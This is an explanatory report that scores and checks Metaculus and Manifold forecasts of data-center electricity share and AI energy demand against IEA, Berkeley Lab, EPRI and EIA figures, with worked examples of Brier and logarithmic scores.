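# Metaculus forecasts of AI data-center electricity demand, scored against reported figures

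## What Metaculus has asked, and how a forecast is scored

Metaculus is an online platform where people forecast future events, and some of its questions concern the electricity that artificial intelligence will need. That electricity goes to data centers: buildings full of servers, storage and network equipment, with cooling and other machinery to keep it all running. Servers alone account for about 60% of demand in a modern data center on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. (The IEA, or International Energy Agency, is an intergovernmental body whose figures will settle one of the Metaculus questions below.)

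Forecasters on Metaculus have predicted data centers' share of the world's electricity, the size of the chip clusters that train AI models, and whether the US will begin work on a nuclear-powered data center. Most of these questions have not resolved, and several have fewer than 25 forecasters. Open questions can only be assessed provisionally, which requires a different method from scoring resolved ones.

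### How Metaculus works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Users submit forecasts rather than trade shares as they would on a prediction market, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. They enter a probability for a yes/no question and draw a probability distribution over a range of values for a numerical question. They can revise their forecasts until the question closes.

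The community prediction on Metaculus is the weighted median of users' most recent forecasts. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight and leaves out bots by default. For numerical questions, it also shows the 25th and 75th percentiles. The range between them, called the interquartile range, holds the middle half of the forecast distribution.

The median can move sharply when a question has few forecasters. In Metaculus's example, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, although Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user renews it. That is a little over five months on a question that runs from July 2025 to January 2030, so the number of forecasters shown on the page may exceed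 the number of forecasts still active.

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question, which means officially settling it. They follow the written resolution criteria and use the background notes only as context, if at all. A yes/no question can resolve as Yes, No, Ambiguous (nobody can establish what happened) or Annulled (the facts are clear, but the question did not account for them). Metaculus does not score Ambiguous or Annulled questions.

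The source of the numbers is usually the weak point in a data-center question. If a source disappears, administrators look for a functional equivalent. They once resolved a question about the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022 as Ambiguous because Microsoft's report no longer included the figure and they could not find a substitute. If a source changes its method, they accept the new figure when they judge the change minor. After a substantial change, they use the old method or another credible source with similar estimates, and they annul the question if neither is available. Estimates of data-center electricity often come from models, such as the one based on equipment shipments in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). A new model could easily change the answer even if electricity use stayed the same, and US estimates already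 disagree with one another.

### The questions

Some of these questions are about energy and others are closer to power. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Converting a company's announced gigawatts this way often gives only an upper limit on energy use, because the figure may be interconnection capacity, the maximum supply requested from the grid, which is usually well above a site's average use. The figure may also be IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone, or facility power, which adds cooling and other loads.

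Data-center share means data centers' annual electricity use divided by all electricity used in the same place that year. Two Metaculus questions cover this share, both for the whole world. Question 38872, *What percentage of global electricity consumption will be attributed to data centers* (2025), takes a numerical forecast for 2029. Question 15610 is a yes/no question on whether the share will pass 10% in 2030. Manifold, a separate site where users trade on outcomes, reproduces the wording and rule of question 15610 in *Will data centres consume more than 10% of global electricity usage*. The percentage on that page comes from Manifold's traders and is not a Metaculus forecast. Searches found no Metaculus question on data centers' share of US electricity.

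*How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* (2023) is a question group with one forecast per year. It measures clusters in GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training, so converting its forecasts to gigawatts requires assuming a power draw per chip. A question more directly about electricity is *In 2029, will a single AI training run consume as much electricity* as a city of 100,000 people does in a month. It had 6 forecasters in December 2024, and Metaculus showed 10 in June 2026. Users enter both their own forecast and their guess at the crowd's median, so it is easy to quote the wrong number.

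Questions about power deals are even scarcer. The only question found that ties a power source to a data center is the one about a nuclear-powered site on a US military base. Metaculus lists it beside *Before 2030, will it be announced that the fueling of the UAMPS* (2022), a question about a small reactor project in Idaho. The same list has a question on how many gigawatts of new nuclear power will start up in the US by 2035 (8 forecasters), but its wording does not mention data centers.

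The Metaculus question closest to growth in electricity demand is *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The question covers all energy, not only electricity, and its five-year period starts from an event with no date. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, has a more conventional question that can serve as a comparison, *How much net electricity will the US generate in 2026*.

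Two of the forecaster counts in the table come from lists of similar questions on the pages of unrelated questions. The count for question 38872 is from *What percent of the European Union's gas storage capacity will be full* (RyanBeck, 2025), and the count for question 18236 is from *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020). Long question wordings are trimmed in the table.

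| Number | Question | Opened | Forecasters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15610 | Will data centres consume more than 10% of global electricity usage for the year 2030? | No date in Manifold's copy | No count in Manifold's copy | Unresolved; concerns 2030 |
| 38872 | What percentage of global electricity consumption will be attributed to data centers in 2029? | 14 July 2025 | 15 (November 2025) | Open; closes 1 January 2030 |
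| 18236 | How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model be, at the end of each year? | 16 August 2023 | 42 (November 2025) | Closing date 31 December 2025; scheduled resolution 1 January 2026 |
| 30336 | In 2029, will a single AI training run consume as much electricity in one month as a city of 100,000 people? | By December 2024 | 10 (June 2026) | Open in June 2026 |
| (parent of 39224) | Will the US start the process of building a nuclear-powered data center at a military base before 2029? | By 18 August 2025 | 23 (October 2025) | Open in October 2025 |
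| 39224 | Will the community prediction on the military-base question be above 28% on 31 August 2025? | 18 August 2025 | 45 | Resolved Yes, 31 August 2025 |
| (no number) | Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption? | 22 July 2024 | 19 | Closing date 1 January 2036 |

The list is probably not complete. In July 2026, Metaculus listed 22 questions in its series *AI Training and Compute*, which covers the cost and supply of computing power and the size of models. Another 16 are in a series on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027. That series seems less likely to include relevant questions, because its announcement, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025), describes it as covering AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight, and doesn't mention electricity.

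### From a forecast to a score

The scorer should choose the forecast date before looking at the outcome. The community prediction changes as people update their forecasts, so someone who chooses the date afterwards can make the crowd look accurate or inaccurate.

The resolution rule for question 15610, as copied on Manifold, includes details that its title omits. Administrators are to take the IEA's estimate of data-center energy use, excluding cryptocurrency mining. If the IEA gives a range, they average the two ends, so 220–320 TWh would count as 270 TWh. They then divide by the IEA's total for 2030, which the rule describes as "total energy usage" but links to a page on electricity consumption. The intended total is almost certainly electricity. Because electricity is only one part of energy use, dividing by all energy would make 10% far harder to reach. If the IEA has not published the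 figures by 1 July 2032, administrators may use another source, provided both numbers come from it.

The next step is to find the source that the rule names and take its figure for the right year. If that figure does not exist yet, the question has no score.

Once it does exist, the simplest measure for a yes/no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability of Yes, and o is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast gets 0, a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25, and a forecast of 100% for the wrong answer gets 1. Metaculus reports that its community prediction averaged 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021.

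Metaculus's own baseline score is logarithmic, and higher is better. The April 2024 version of its *Scores FAQ* has the formula for yes/no questions:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

P is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The two measures differ on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the baseline score is −564. If the forecast was 0.1%, the lowest that Metaculus accepts, the Brier score is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the baseline score falls to −897. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

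For numerical questions the rule is:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln d − ln b) / 2

Here d is the height of the forecast distribution at the true value, on a scale where a flat forecast across the whole range has a height of about 1, and b is the height Metaculus assigns to that flat forecast. The value of b is 1 if forecasters cannot put probability outside the range, 0.95 if they can at one end, and 0.9 if they can at both. When b is 1, a forecast twice as high as the flat one at the true value scores about +35, and one half as high scores about −35. If the true value falls above or below the range, Metaculus scores the probability placed on that side, as it would on a yes/no question.

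A median and two quartiles are not enough to compute this score, because they do not give d, the height that a reader has to take from the question's chart. They still give some sense of what a score means. On one entry in Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the answer was $178 million. The community's median was about $128 million, its interquartile range ran from about $60 million to $214 million, and its baseline score was 18.0.

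Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole life of a question, so a forecast counts for as long as it stands. In an example in the current *Scores FAQ*, a user misses the first day of a five-day question, then forecasts 40%, 70% and finally 80%, with the 70% standing for two days. The question resolves Yes. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. If a question resolves early, Metaculus also fills the remaining days with zeros, which can leave a correct forecaster with a small score. Scoring one dated community prediction gives a "spot" score, which measures the forecast at a single moment and may not match the time-averaged score.

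### A resolved question about another forecast

Question 39224, *Will the community prediction be higher than 28.00% on 2025-08-31* (2025), opened and closed on 18 August 2025. The community gave it 40%, and it resolved Yes on 31 August. The arithmetic is short:

Brier score = (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ 0.40 + 1) ≈ −32

The second figure matches the −32 that Metaculus gives for a 40% forecast in the example above. On both measures, the crowd scored worse than a 50% forecast would have.

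None of this is evidence about electricity. Forecasters were predicting other forecasters' opinions, specifically whether the community prediction on the military-base question would be above 28% thirteen days later. The Yes resolution shows only that it was. The military-base question itself stayed open, and even a Yes on that one would establish only that the US had started a process, which might not use any electricity by 2029.

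The 40% community prediction is also unusual because Metaculus included bots and gave every forecast equal weight, so it should not be averaged with ordinary community predictions. A single miss at 40% is unremarkable, because events with a 40% chance happen quite often.

### Checking a forecast before its deadline

Most of the table cannot be scored for years. An interim check compares an unresolved forecast with the figures reported so far, and it is not a score. It starts from the growth that the forecast requires:

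Required annual growth = (F / R)^(1/n) − 1

F is the forecast value, R is the latest reported value, and n is the number of years between them. The calculation is worth doing for the median and for each end of the interquartile range.

In a hypothetical country, data centers use 2% of electricity, and the community's median forecast for four years later is 4%, with an interquartile range of 3% to 5%. The share would have to grow by 18.9% a year to reach the median, 10.7% to reach the lower quartile, and 25.7% to reach the upper quartile.

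When total electricity demand is rising, data centers' share of it grows more slowly than their electricity use. Data centers' electricity use grew by 17% worldwide in 2025 and total electricity demand by 3%, according to *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade* by Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL), an international organization that works on access to energy. The share therefore grew by 1.17/1.03 − 1, or about 13.6%. At that pace, the invented country's share would reach 3.3% after four years, which is inside the interquartile range but below the median. Comparing the 17% growth in electricity use with the 18.9% annual growth in share required to reach the median would wrongly suggest that the country was nearly on track.

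One year of growth is weak evidence of a trend, so it makes sense to try another rate as well. The IEA's base case projects that data centers' electricity use will grow by about 15% a year from 2024 to 2030, but agreement with that projection would show only that two forecasts agree. An error in the starting value can distort the result more than an error in the growth rate. If R includes cryptocurrency mining and the resolution rule excludes it, the required growth will be too low and the forecast will look safer than it is.

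A yes/no question with a threshold, such as the 10% in question 15610, has no interquartile range. For these questions, the check is whether the trend would reach the threshold in time, and the community's probability can be compared with the answer. The military-base question has no trend to extend, so the only possible check before 2029 is whether the US government has taken a step that would count under the question's resolution rule.

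## Choosing the reported figure for US data centers

Nobody meters the total electricity that US data centers use, so anyone who scores a forecast of their share of US electricity is comparing it with another estimate. Few companies publish their own totals, and almost none include the equipment details needed to compare them, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The US Energy Information Administration also relies on a model. For its 2026 outlook, it began to report data center servers separately from other commercial computing, and it assumed that they draw almost the same power at every hour of the day (OK Energy Today, *Data center electricity use on the rise*, 2026).

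The best-documented estimates come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy. It published one edition in December 2024 and an update in June 2026. The two differ in both their estimates for past years and their projections.

### How the laboratory makes its estimate

The laboratory builds its estimate up from counts of equipment. It buys shipment data from the market-research firm IDC and checks them against data from another firm, Omdia. About seven million AI accelerators (chips that speed up AI calculations) shipped in 2024. GPUs made up 73% of them, and the rest were custom chips such as Google's TPUs. These counts are partly inferred, because analysts often have to divide a manufacturer's revenue by an average price. The laboratory counts all custom chips shipped worldwide as US shipments because it has no data on how many go abroad.

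Next it works out how many machines are running, which it calls the installed base:

Installed base = last year's installed base + shipments − retirements

The number of servers retired in a year equals the number shipped some years earlier. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* assumes that servers with accelerators last five years.

Then comes the power that each machine draws, averaged over the year:

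Average power = U × operating power + (1 − U) × idle power

U is utilization, roughly how heavily the machine is used over the year as a fraction of its maximum. For an AI server, the laboratory sets operating power at 70% of the manufacturer's rated maximum and idle power at 20%. Servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips averaged 74% of their rated maximum in measured training runs, and the laboratory chose 70% to allow for lighter work.

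Multiplying the installed base by average power and by 8,760 hours gives the computing equipment's annual energy use. The last step is to multiply this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy to its computing equipment's energy, which adds cooling and other overhead. The national average PUE was 1.45 in 2024, so overhead was about 31% of the total.

Utilization is the least certain of these inputs. The laboratory assumes 80% for servers that train models. For inference (running a finished model to answer users), it assumed 40% in 2024. Industry experts later said this was much too high, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours, and many are nearly idle the rest of the time. The laboratory then lowered its assumption, which now reaches only 20% in 2030.

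The assumed utilization makes a large difference to estimated electricity use. A server with eight H100 chips has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, so it draws about 7.1 kilowatts when working and 2.0 when idle. It averages 4.08 kilowatts at 40% utilization and 3.06 at 20%. With the PUE of 1.145 that the laboratory estimates for AI facilities, its annual use is about 41 megawatt-hours at 40% utilization and 31 at 20%. Nobody has published measurements that would show which utilization is right.

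### What the two editions estimated

| Year | December 2024 edition | June 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 TWh (4.4% of US electricity) | About 168 TWh, implied by 14% growth to 2024 |
| 2024 | A range, shown on a chart | 192 TWh (4.7%) |
| 2028 | 325–580 TWh (6.7–12.0%) | 464 TWh |
| 2030 | No projection | 649 TWh (11.8%); full range 521–843 TWh (9.5–15.3%) |

Growth rates should come from a single edition. Combining the first edition's 176 TWh for 2023 with the second edition's 192 TWh for 2024 gives growth of 9%, but the laboratory reports 14% because it lowered its 2023 estimate in the second edition.

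The range for 2024 is the only part of the first edition's projection that already has an outcome. The outcome, 192 TWh, was inside the range, near the low end. The laboratory attached no probabilities to the range, so it has no Brier or baseline score. The test was also easy, because the laboratory published the range in December 2024, when the year was almost over, and later judged it with the same model.

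The laboratory attributes the low result mainly to IDC's reduced count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024 and to its own revised assumptions about how much power inference servers use. Both changes correct its understanding of the recent past, so the miss is weak evidence about how well the laboratory forecasts.

An older projection was a harder test and proved less accurate. In 2016 the laboratory expected data centers' electricity use to stay flat through 2020 on current trends, and to be lower if efficiency improved faster. Shehabi and colleagues now estimate that use in 2018–2020 was above all of those scenarios, which did not anticipate the growth of AI. The laboratory has therefore erred both high and low.

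Only an interim check is possible for 2028. From 192 TWh in 2024, electricity use would have to grow by 14% a year to reach the bottom of the first edition's range and by 32% a year to reach the top. It grew by 14% in 2024. In the laboratory's new reference case, its central projection, growth rises to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, but the 2025 figure is partly projected and the 2026 figure is entirely projected.

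### Why the outlook rose while the past fell

Part of the rise in the headline range, from 6.7–12.0% to 9.5–15.3%, comes from the change in forecast year from 2028 to 2030. For 2028, the new reference case of 464 TWh is close to the middle of the old range.

The rest of the difference comes from the chips. IDC now forecasts far fewer accelerator shipments in 2030 than it did before, in some cases half as many, but its revenue forecasts have risen as the market moves toward fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Fewer chips in 2023 and 2024 meant less electricity use in those years. The laboratory expects annual US shipments of servers with accelerators to rise from about 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030, and many of those servers will draw more power than today's. Electricity use can therefore start lower than previously estimated and still easily end up higher.

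The 521–843 TWh range for 2030 is not an interquartile range, and a forecaster should not read it as one. The laboratory got its ends by pushing every uncertain assumption in the same direction at once, which it considers unlikely. Changing one assumption at a time gives a better idea of what matters:

| Change to the reference case | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | 11.8% |
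| 15% fewer accelerators shipped | 578 TWh | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom chips shipped | 664 TWh | 12.1% |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | 10.7% |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | 14.2% |

The largest change comes from inference servers, for which the laboratory has the least data. Measuring their utilization properly could change the official share by a percentage point or two.

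The share also depends on all other electricity demand, as Berkeley Lab (2025) noted about its first edition. The 11.8% relies on a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, and that forecast implies 24% growth in all other demand between 2024 and 2030. If other demand grew half as much, the same 649 TWh would be about 12.9% of the total.

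### A second estimate, from construction projects

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the power industry, counts building projects instead of chips. Its report *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. That range is about 60% higher than EPRI's previous one, mainly because companies announced many new projects.

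EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the assumptions behind each scenario. The low scenario (9%) assumes that most projects now under construction will be running by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario (13%) includes all projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. The 17% scenario includes all projects under construction or in advanced planning and 30% of those in early planning.

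I would expect the high scenario to be the hardest to reach, given how many projects fail.

*Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) quotes Thomas Wilson, who led the EPRI work, as saying there was "a lot of uncertainty about how much of this actually gets completed". In the same article, the research firm Sightline Climate estimates that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 may be delayed or never built. For the largest sites, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that developers will cancel or scale back 51% of the projects proposed from 2021 to 2024.

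The laboratory's range of 9.5–15.3% falls within EPRI's. This agreement is mildly reassuring because chip shipments and construction plans can depart from expectations independently, although both depend on the same companies continuing to spend. EPRI also includes cryptocurrency mining in its capacity estimates, while the laboratory excludes it.

### Where 6% and 7% come from

For 2024, the laboratory's 4.7% and EPRI's 4–5% agree well enough. Other published figures for the present share are 6% or more.

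Part of the gap comes from comparing different years. If US electricity demand grew by 2.1% in 2025, as in the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, and by another 2% in 2026, the laboratory's reference case would put data centers at about 5.6% of US electricity demand in 2025 and 7.1% in 2026. A claim that the share is 6% "now" could therefore be roughly right in 2026 but wrong for 2024.

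One 6% figure comes from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* gives the IDCA's estimates that US data centers have 29.2 GW of capacity and use 6% of the country's electricity. Running 29.2 GW all year would take 256 TWh, or about 6.1% of US electricity in 2025. The match suggests that the IDCA assumed data centers always run at full capacity, though it could be a coincidence.

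*US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (The Deep Dive) credits the 7% figure to the IEA's Global Energy Review. That figure is hard to reconcile with the agency's own growth figures. *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* (Bove, 2026) reports, from the same review, that data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025. Total demand grew 2.1%, and half of that growth is about 43 TWh. Adding this to the laboratory's 192 TWh gives 235 TWh, or 5.6% of demand, which almost exactly matches the result from the laboratory's own growth rate. To reach 7% in 2025, data centers would have had to use about 249 TWh in 2024, far more than either the laboratory or EPRI estimates.

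Using capacity figures can cause a much larger error than this. The laboratory's 192 TWh is an average draw of about 22 GW, but the laboratory estimates that data centers use only around 50% of their interconnection capacity, so 192 TWh corresponds to about 44 GW of that capacity. Its 649 TWh for 2030 corresponds to 148 GW, and converting 148 GW back to energy at full power would give twice the correct figure.

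S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports a still larger figure: 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to large, leased and crypto-mining data centers in 2025. Drawn constantly for a full year, that would be 564 TWh, or 13.5% of US electricity. The 64.4 GW is almost certainly capacity or peak supply.

A narrower definition can also lower the share. A Harvard-led study put the electricity use of 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies, at 82 TWh over the 12 months from May 2024. That was 1.8% of national consumption, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). The study leaves out smaller sites, so it does not contradict the 4.7%. A different 6% figure, from Koomey's *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026), is the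 share of the world's electricity that all computing used in 2024.

### Rules for choosing a figure

The scorer should use the source named in the question, even if a better one exists, because forecasters were predicting what that source would publish. If the question names no source, or the check is informal, the scorer should pick one before looking at the numbers and say which one.

Data-center consumption and total US consumption should come from the same source when calculating the share. The Harvard-led study's 82 TWh and 1.8% imply total US consumption of roughly 4,560 TWh, while the laboratory's 192 TWh and 4.7% imply about 4,090 TWh. Dividing the laboratory's 192 TWh by the larger total would lower the share from 4.7% to 4.2%.

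The scorer should also use the edition available when the question resolves, and record its date, because later editions can revise figures for past years. The laboratory's 2016 report estimated that data centers used about 70 TWh in 2014, and its December 2024 edition lowered that estimate by 17%, to 58 TWh. If a later edition changes the answer, the scorer can report the new figure beside the original score.

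Finally, the deadline has to allow for the publication lag. The laboratory published its estimate for 2023 about 12 months after that year ended, and its estimate for 2024 about 18 months after. It also has no fixed schedule, and the December 2024 edition was only the third such report in nearly 20 years. A question about 2028 that relies on the laboratory's estimate may not be resolvable until mid-2030.

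To see how much these choices matter, suppose the community prediction was a 70% chance that data centers used more than 4.5% of US electricity in 2024.

| Figure used to resolve the question | Share | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's June 2026 edition | 4.7% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Midpoint of EPRI's 4–5% | 4.5% | No | 0.49 |
| The laboratory's 192 TWh divided by the Harvard-led study's implied total | 4.2% | No | 0.49 |

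The third row breaks the rule about using one source, but the second is a reasonable reading of a reputable estimate, and using it makes a good forecast score badly. Resolving the question too early could have the same effect. At the end of 2025, the laboratory's latest historical figure was still 4.4%, for 2023, and an administrator who used it would have resolved the question No based on the wrong year. News coverage is no safer as a source. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) covers the edition that contains the 4.7% estimate but gives the current share as "roughly 4.5 percent".

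## Scoring forecasts of data-center share and electricity demand

Both Metaculus questions about data-center share are global, and data centers use a much smaller share of electricity worldwide than in the US. The IEA's estimate for 2024 is about 1.5%, roughly a third of Berkeley Lab's US figure. Neither question has resolved, but the IEA has published enough for an interim check of both.

### Question 38872: the share in 2029

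In October 2025 the community prediction was 6.31%, with 14 forecasters, according to Metaculus. In November it was 6.28%, with 15 forecasters and an interquartile range of 3.8% to 8.92%, according to the list of similar questions on RyanBeck's page. This is the latest value found, so the check applies to the forecast as of November 2025.

Metaculus set the spot scoring time at 19 July 2025, five days after the question opened, so a spot score will use a forecast that may differ from both forecasts above. The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 February 2030, but the IEA probably won't have published its estimate for 2029 by then, since its estimate for 2024 came out in April 2025. Administrators would have to wait for it or settle the question with an older projection.

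In its 2025 base case, the IEA projected that data centers would go from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the agency estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030, only 5 TWh more than it projected before a year of very heavy investment. The outlook seems similar in November's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Its main scenarios moved little from the year before, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, and a 2026 Euronews headline still reads *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*.

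The check also needs a figure for world electricity demand in 2029. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts demand at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and 30,700 TWh in 2027. Adding 3.6% a year after 2027, the average rate the agency expects for 2026–2030, gives about 33,000 TWh in 2029.

| | Share in 2029 | Data centers' electricity use in 2029 | Annual growth needed from 2025 |
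|---|---|---|---|
| Upper quartile | 8.92% | 2,940 TWh | 57% |
| Community prediction (median) | 6.28% | 2,070 TWh | 44% |
| Lower quartile | 3.8% | 1,250 TWh | 27% |
| Growth stays at 2025's rate | 2.8% | 910 TWh | 17% |
| Path to the IEA's 950 TWh in 2030 | 2.5% | 830 TWh | 14% |

For the median forecast to be right, electricity use would have to grow by 38% a year for the five years after 2024. It grew by 17% in 2025, so it would now have to grow by 44% a year for the remaining four. The share would have to rise by about 39% a year, but it rose by less than 14% in 2025.

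### Could AI growth close the gap?

The best argument for the forecasters is that AI is growing much faster than the rest of the industry. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the agency expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. Because a data center can be running within two or three years, projects that start in 2027 could still affect the 2029 figure.

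Still, AI started as a small part of the total. The IEA estimated that AI servers used 15% of data centers' electricity in 2024, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*. That is about 62 TWh, and 50% growth would bring it to 93 TWh in 2025. The research firm Gartner (2025) also gives 93 TWh for "AI-optimized" servers that year, although the definitions differ and the exact match is partly luck. The rest of data centers' use would then have grown by about 11%. If both rates continued through 2029, AI would use about 470 TWh that year and the rest about 595 TWh. The total would be 3.2% of the world's electricity, still below the lower quartile.

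To reach the median, AI's electricity use would have to double every year from 2025 to 2029.

The starting figure may be too low. Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who studies computing's energy use, thinks the IEA underestimates AI's share. If AI used twice as much electricity in 2024 as the agency estimates, and its use still grew by 50% a year, the same calculation gives 3.9% in 2029, just inside the interquartile range. This assumes that other uses grow by only about 3% a year, which keeps the 2025 total at 485 TWh.

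Higher US projections also bring the world share only a little closer to the forecasts. The IEA's 2025 base case implies that US data centers will use about 425 TWh in 2030. Replacing that figure with Berkeley Lab's reference case of 649 TWh raises the world share to about 3.4%, and even the laboratory's extreme high case raises it only to about 4%.

Construction is fast. Citing the new outlook, *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that the IEA now tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, that capacity has grown tenfold in two years, and that fewer than 100 AI projects add up to 50 GW, about as much as Britain's peak demand. But 50 GW running at full power all year would use 438 TWh. Adding all of it to the 2025 total, including any part that was already running, would bring the 2029 share to 2.8%.

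Supply is also a problem for the forecasters. The IEA expects a shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and thinks bottlenecks like this have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It sees room for higher demand after 2030, but that would be too late for this question. In Lift-Off, the agency's most expansive 2025 scenario, data centers use just over 1,700 TWh in 2035, or 4.4% of the world's electricity. The Metaculus median requires more than that in 2029.

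The IEA could be wrong, although Gartner's figures imply a similar total for 2030, about 980 TWh. The median still looks much too high, and a share between 2.5% and 3.5% seems most likely if administrators use the IEA's estimate or a similar one. The question had no comments in October 2025, so it is hard to know why the forecasts were so high. Some forecasters may have been thinking of the US share, which is close to 6%.

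The crowd put a quarter of its probability below 3.8%, so an outcome of 3% would not prove that it was badly calibrated. Well-calibrated forecasters should see results below their lower quartile about a quarter of the time.

### Question 15610: more than 10% in 2030

Searches did not find Metaculus's community prediction for question 15610, so it cannot be checked here. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question gave a 44% chance in July 2025 and 56% in February 2026. Only 18 traders had taken part by then, so one or two of them could have caused the whole increase.

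The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. To exceed a 10% share, data centers would need more than 3,360 TWh, about three and a half times what the agency projects for them. Their use would have to grow by 47% a year from 2025. If the question resolves No, Manifold's 56% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.31, its earlier 44% forecast would get 0.19, and a 5% forecast would get 0.0025.

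Manifold's traders seem even more bullish than the Metaculus forecasters on question 38872. If the share reached 6.28% in 2029 and grew at the same pace for one more year, it would be about 8.7% in 2030, still short of the threshold.

Traders in Manifold's *Will Data Centres use ≥450TWh electricity in 2024?* put the chance at 18% in September 2024, when the 10% question already stood at 44%. The IEA later estimated that data centers used 415 TWh that year. If the market resolved No on that basis, the forecast's Brier score was 0.03.

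The background text may explain some of the difference. It cites a 2018 *Nature* article that projected just below 10% for 2030, and it notes that data centers used 14% of Ireland's electricity in 2021. Someone who starts from those numbers might think 10% is about as likely as not. The text also gives the IEA's estimate for 2021, 220–320 TWh, which was only about 1% of the world's electricity. That estimate is a much better starting point, since Ireland is a small country with an unusual number of data centers.

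The phrase "total energy usage" in the resolution rule could matter even more. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of about 120,000 TWh. 950 TWh is 0.8% of that, and reaching 10% would take more than a third of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. Administrators will almost certainly divide by total electricity use, but a forecaster who read the phrase literally would give a probability near zero, and the crowd's forecast may combine both readings.

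The rule's fallback to other sources is less worrying, though it could let in a source that counts more than data centers. For example, Koomey's figure of 6% for 2024 covers all computing, and that share would pass 10% in 2030 if it grew by about 9% a year. Administrators should reject such a figure because the rule is about data centers. If there are no other sources, the question resolves as Ambiguous. Administrators probably won't need the fallback, since the IEA published estimates in both 2025 and 2026.

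### US electricity demand

Searches found no Metaculus question on growth in US electricity demand. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes forecasts every month, and these give an idea of how hard such a question would be to answer.

| EIA outlook | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 4,199 TWh | 4,267 TWh | Not reported |
| July 2026 | 4,195 TWh (actual) | 4,269 TWh | 4,399 TWh |
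| August 2026 | 4,195 TWh (actual) | 4,268 TWh | 4,391 TWh |

The December forecast comes from DiSavino (2025), in *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026*, and the July figures from Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). With about three weeks of 2025 left, the EIA's forecast was 4 TWh too high, an error of 0.1%. This accuracy took little skill because most of the year had already passed. Much simpler methods also do well. In *After more than a decade of little change* (2025), published in May, the EIA expected consumption to grow by an average of 1.7% a year from 2020 to 2026. Adding 1.7% to the 4,110 TWh used in 2024 gives 4,180 TWh for 2025, which is 0.4% too low.

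A Metaculus question on the annual total could produce excellent scores that are weak evidence of forecasting skill. To test skill, the question would need a forecast date early in the year or a threshold close to the expected value.

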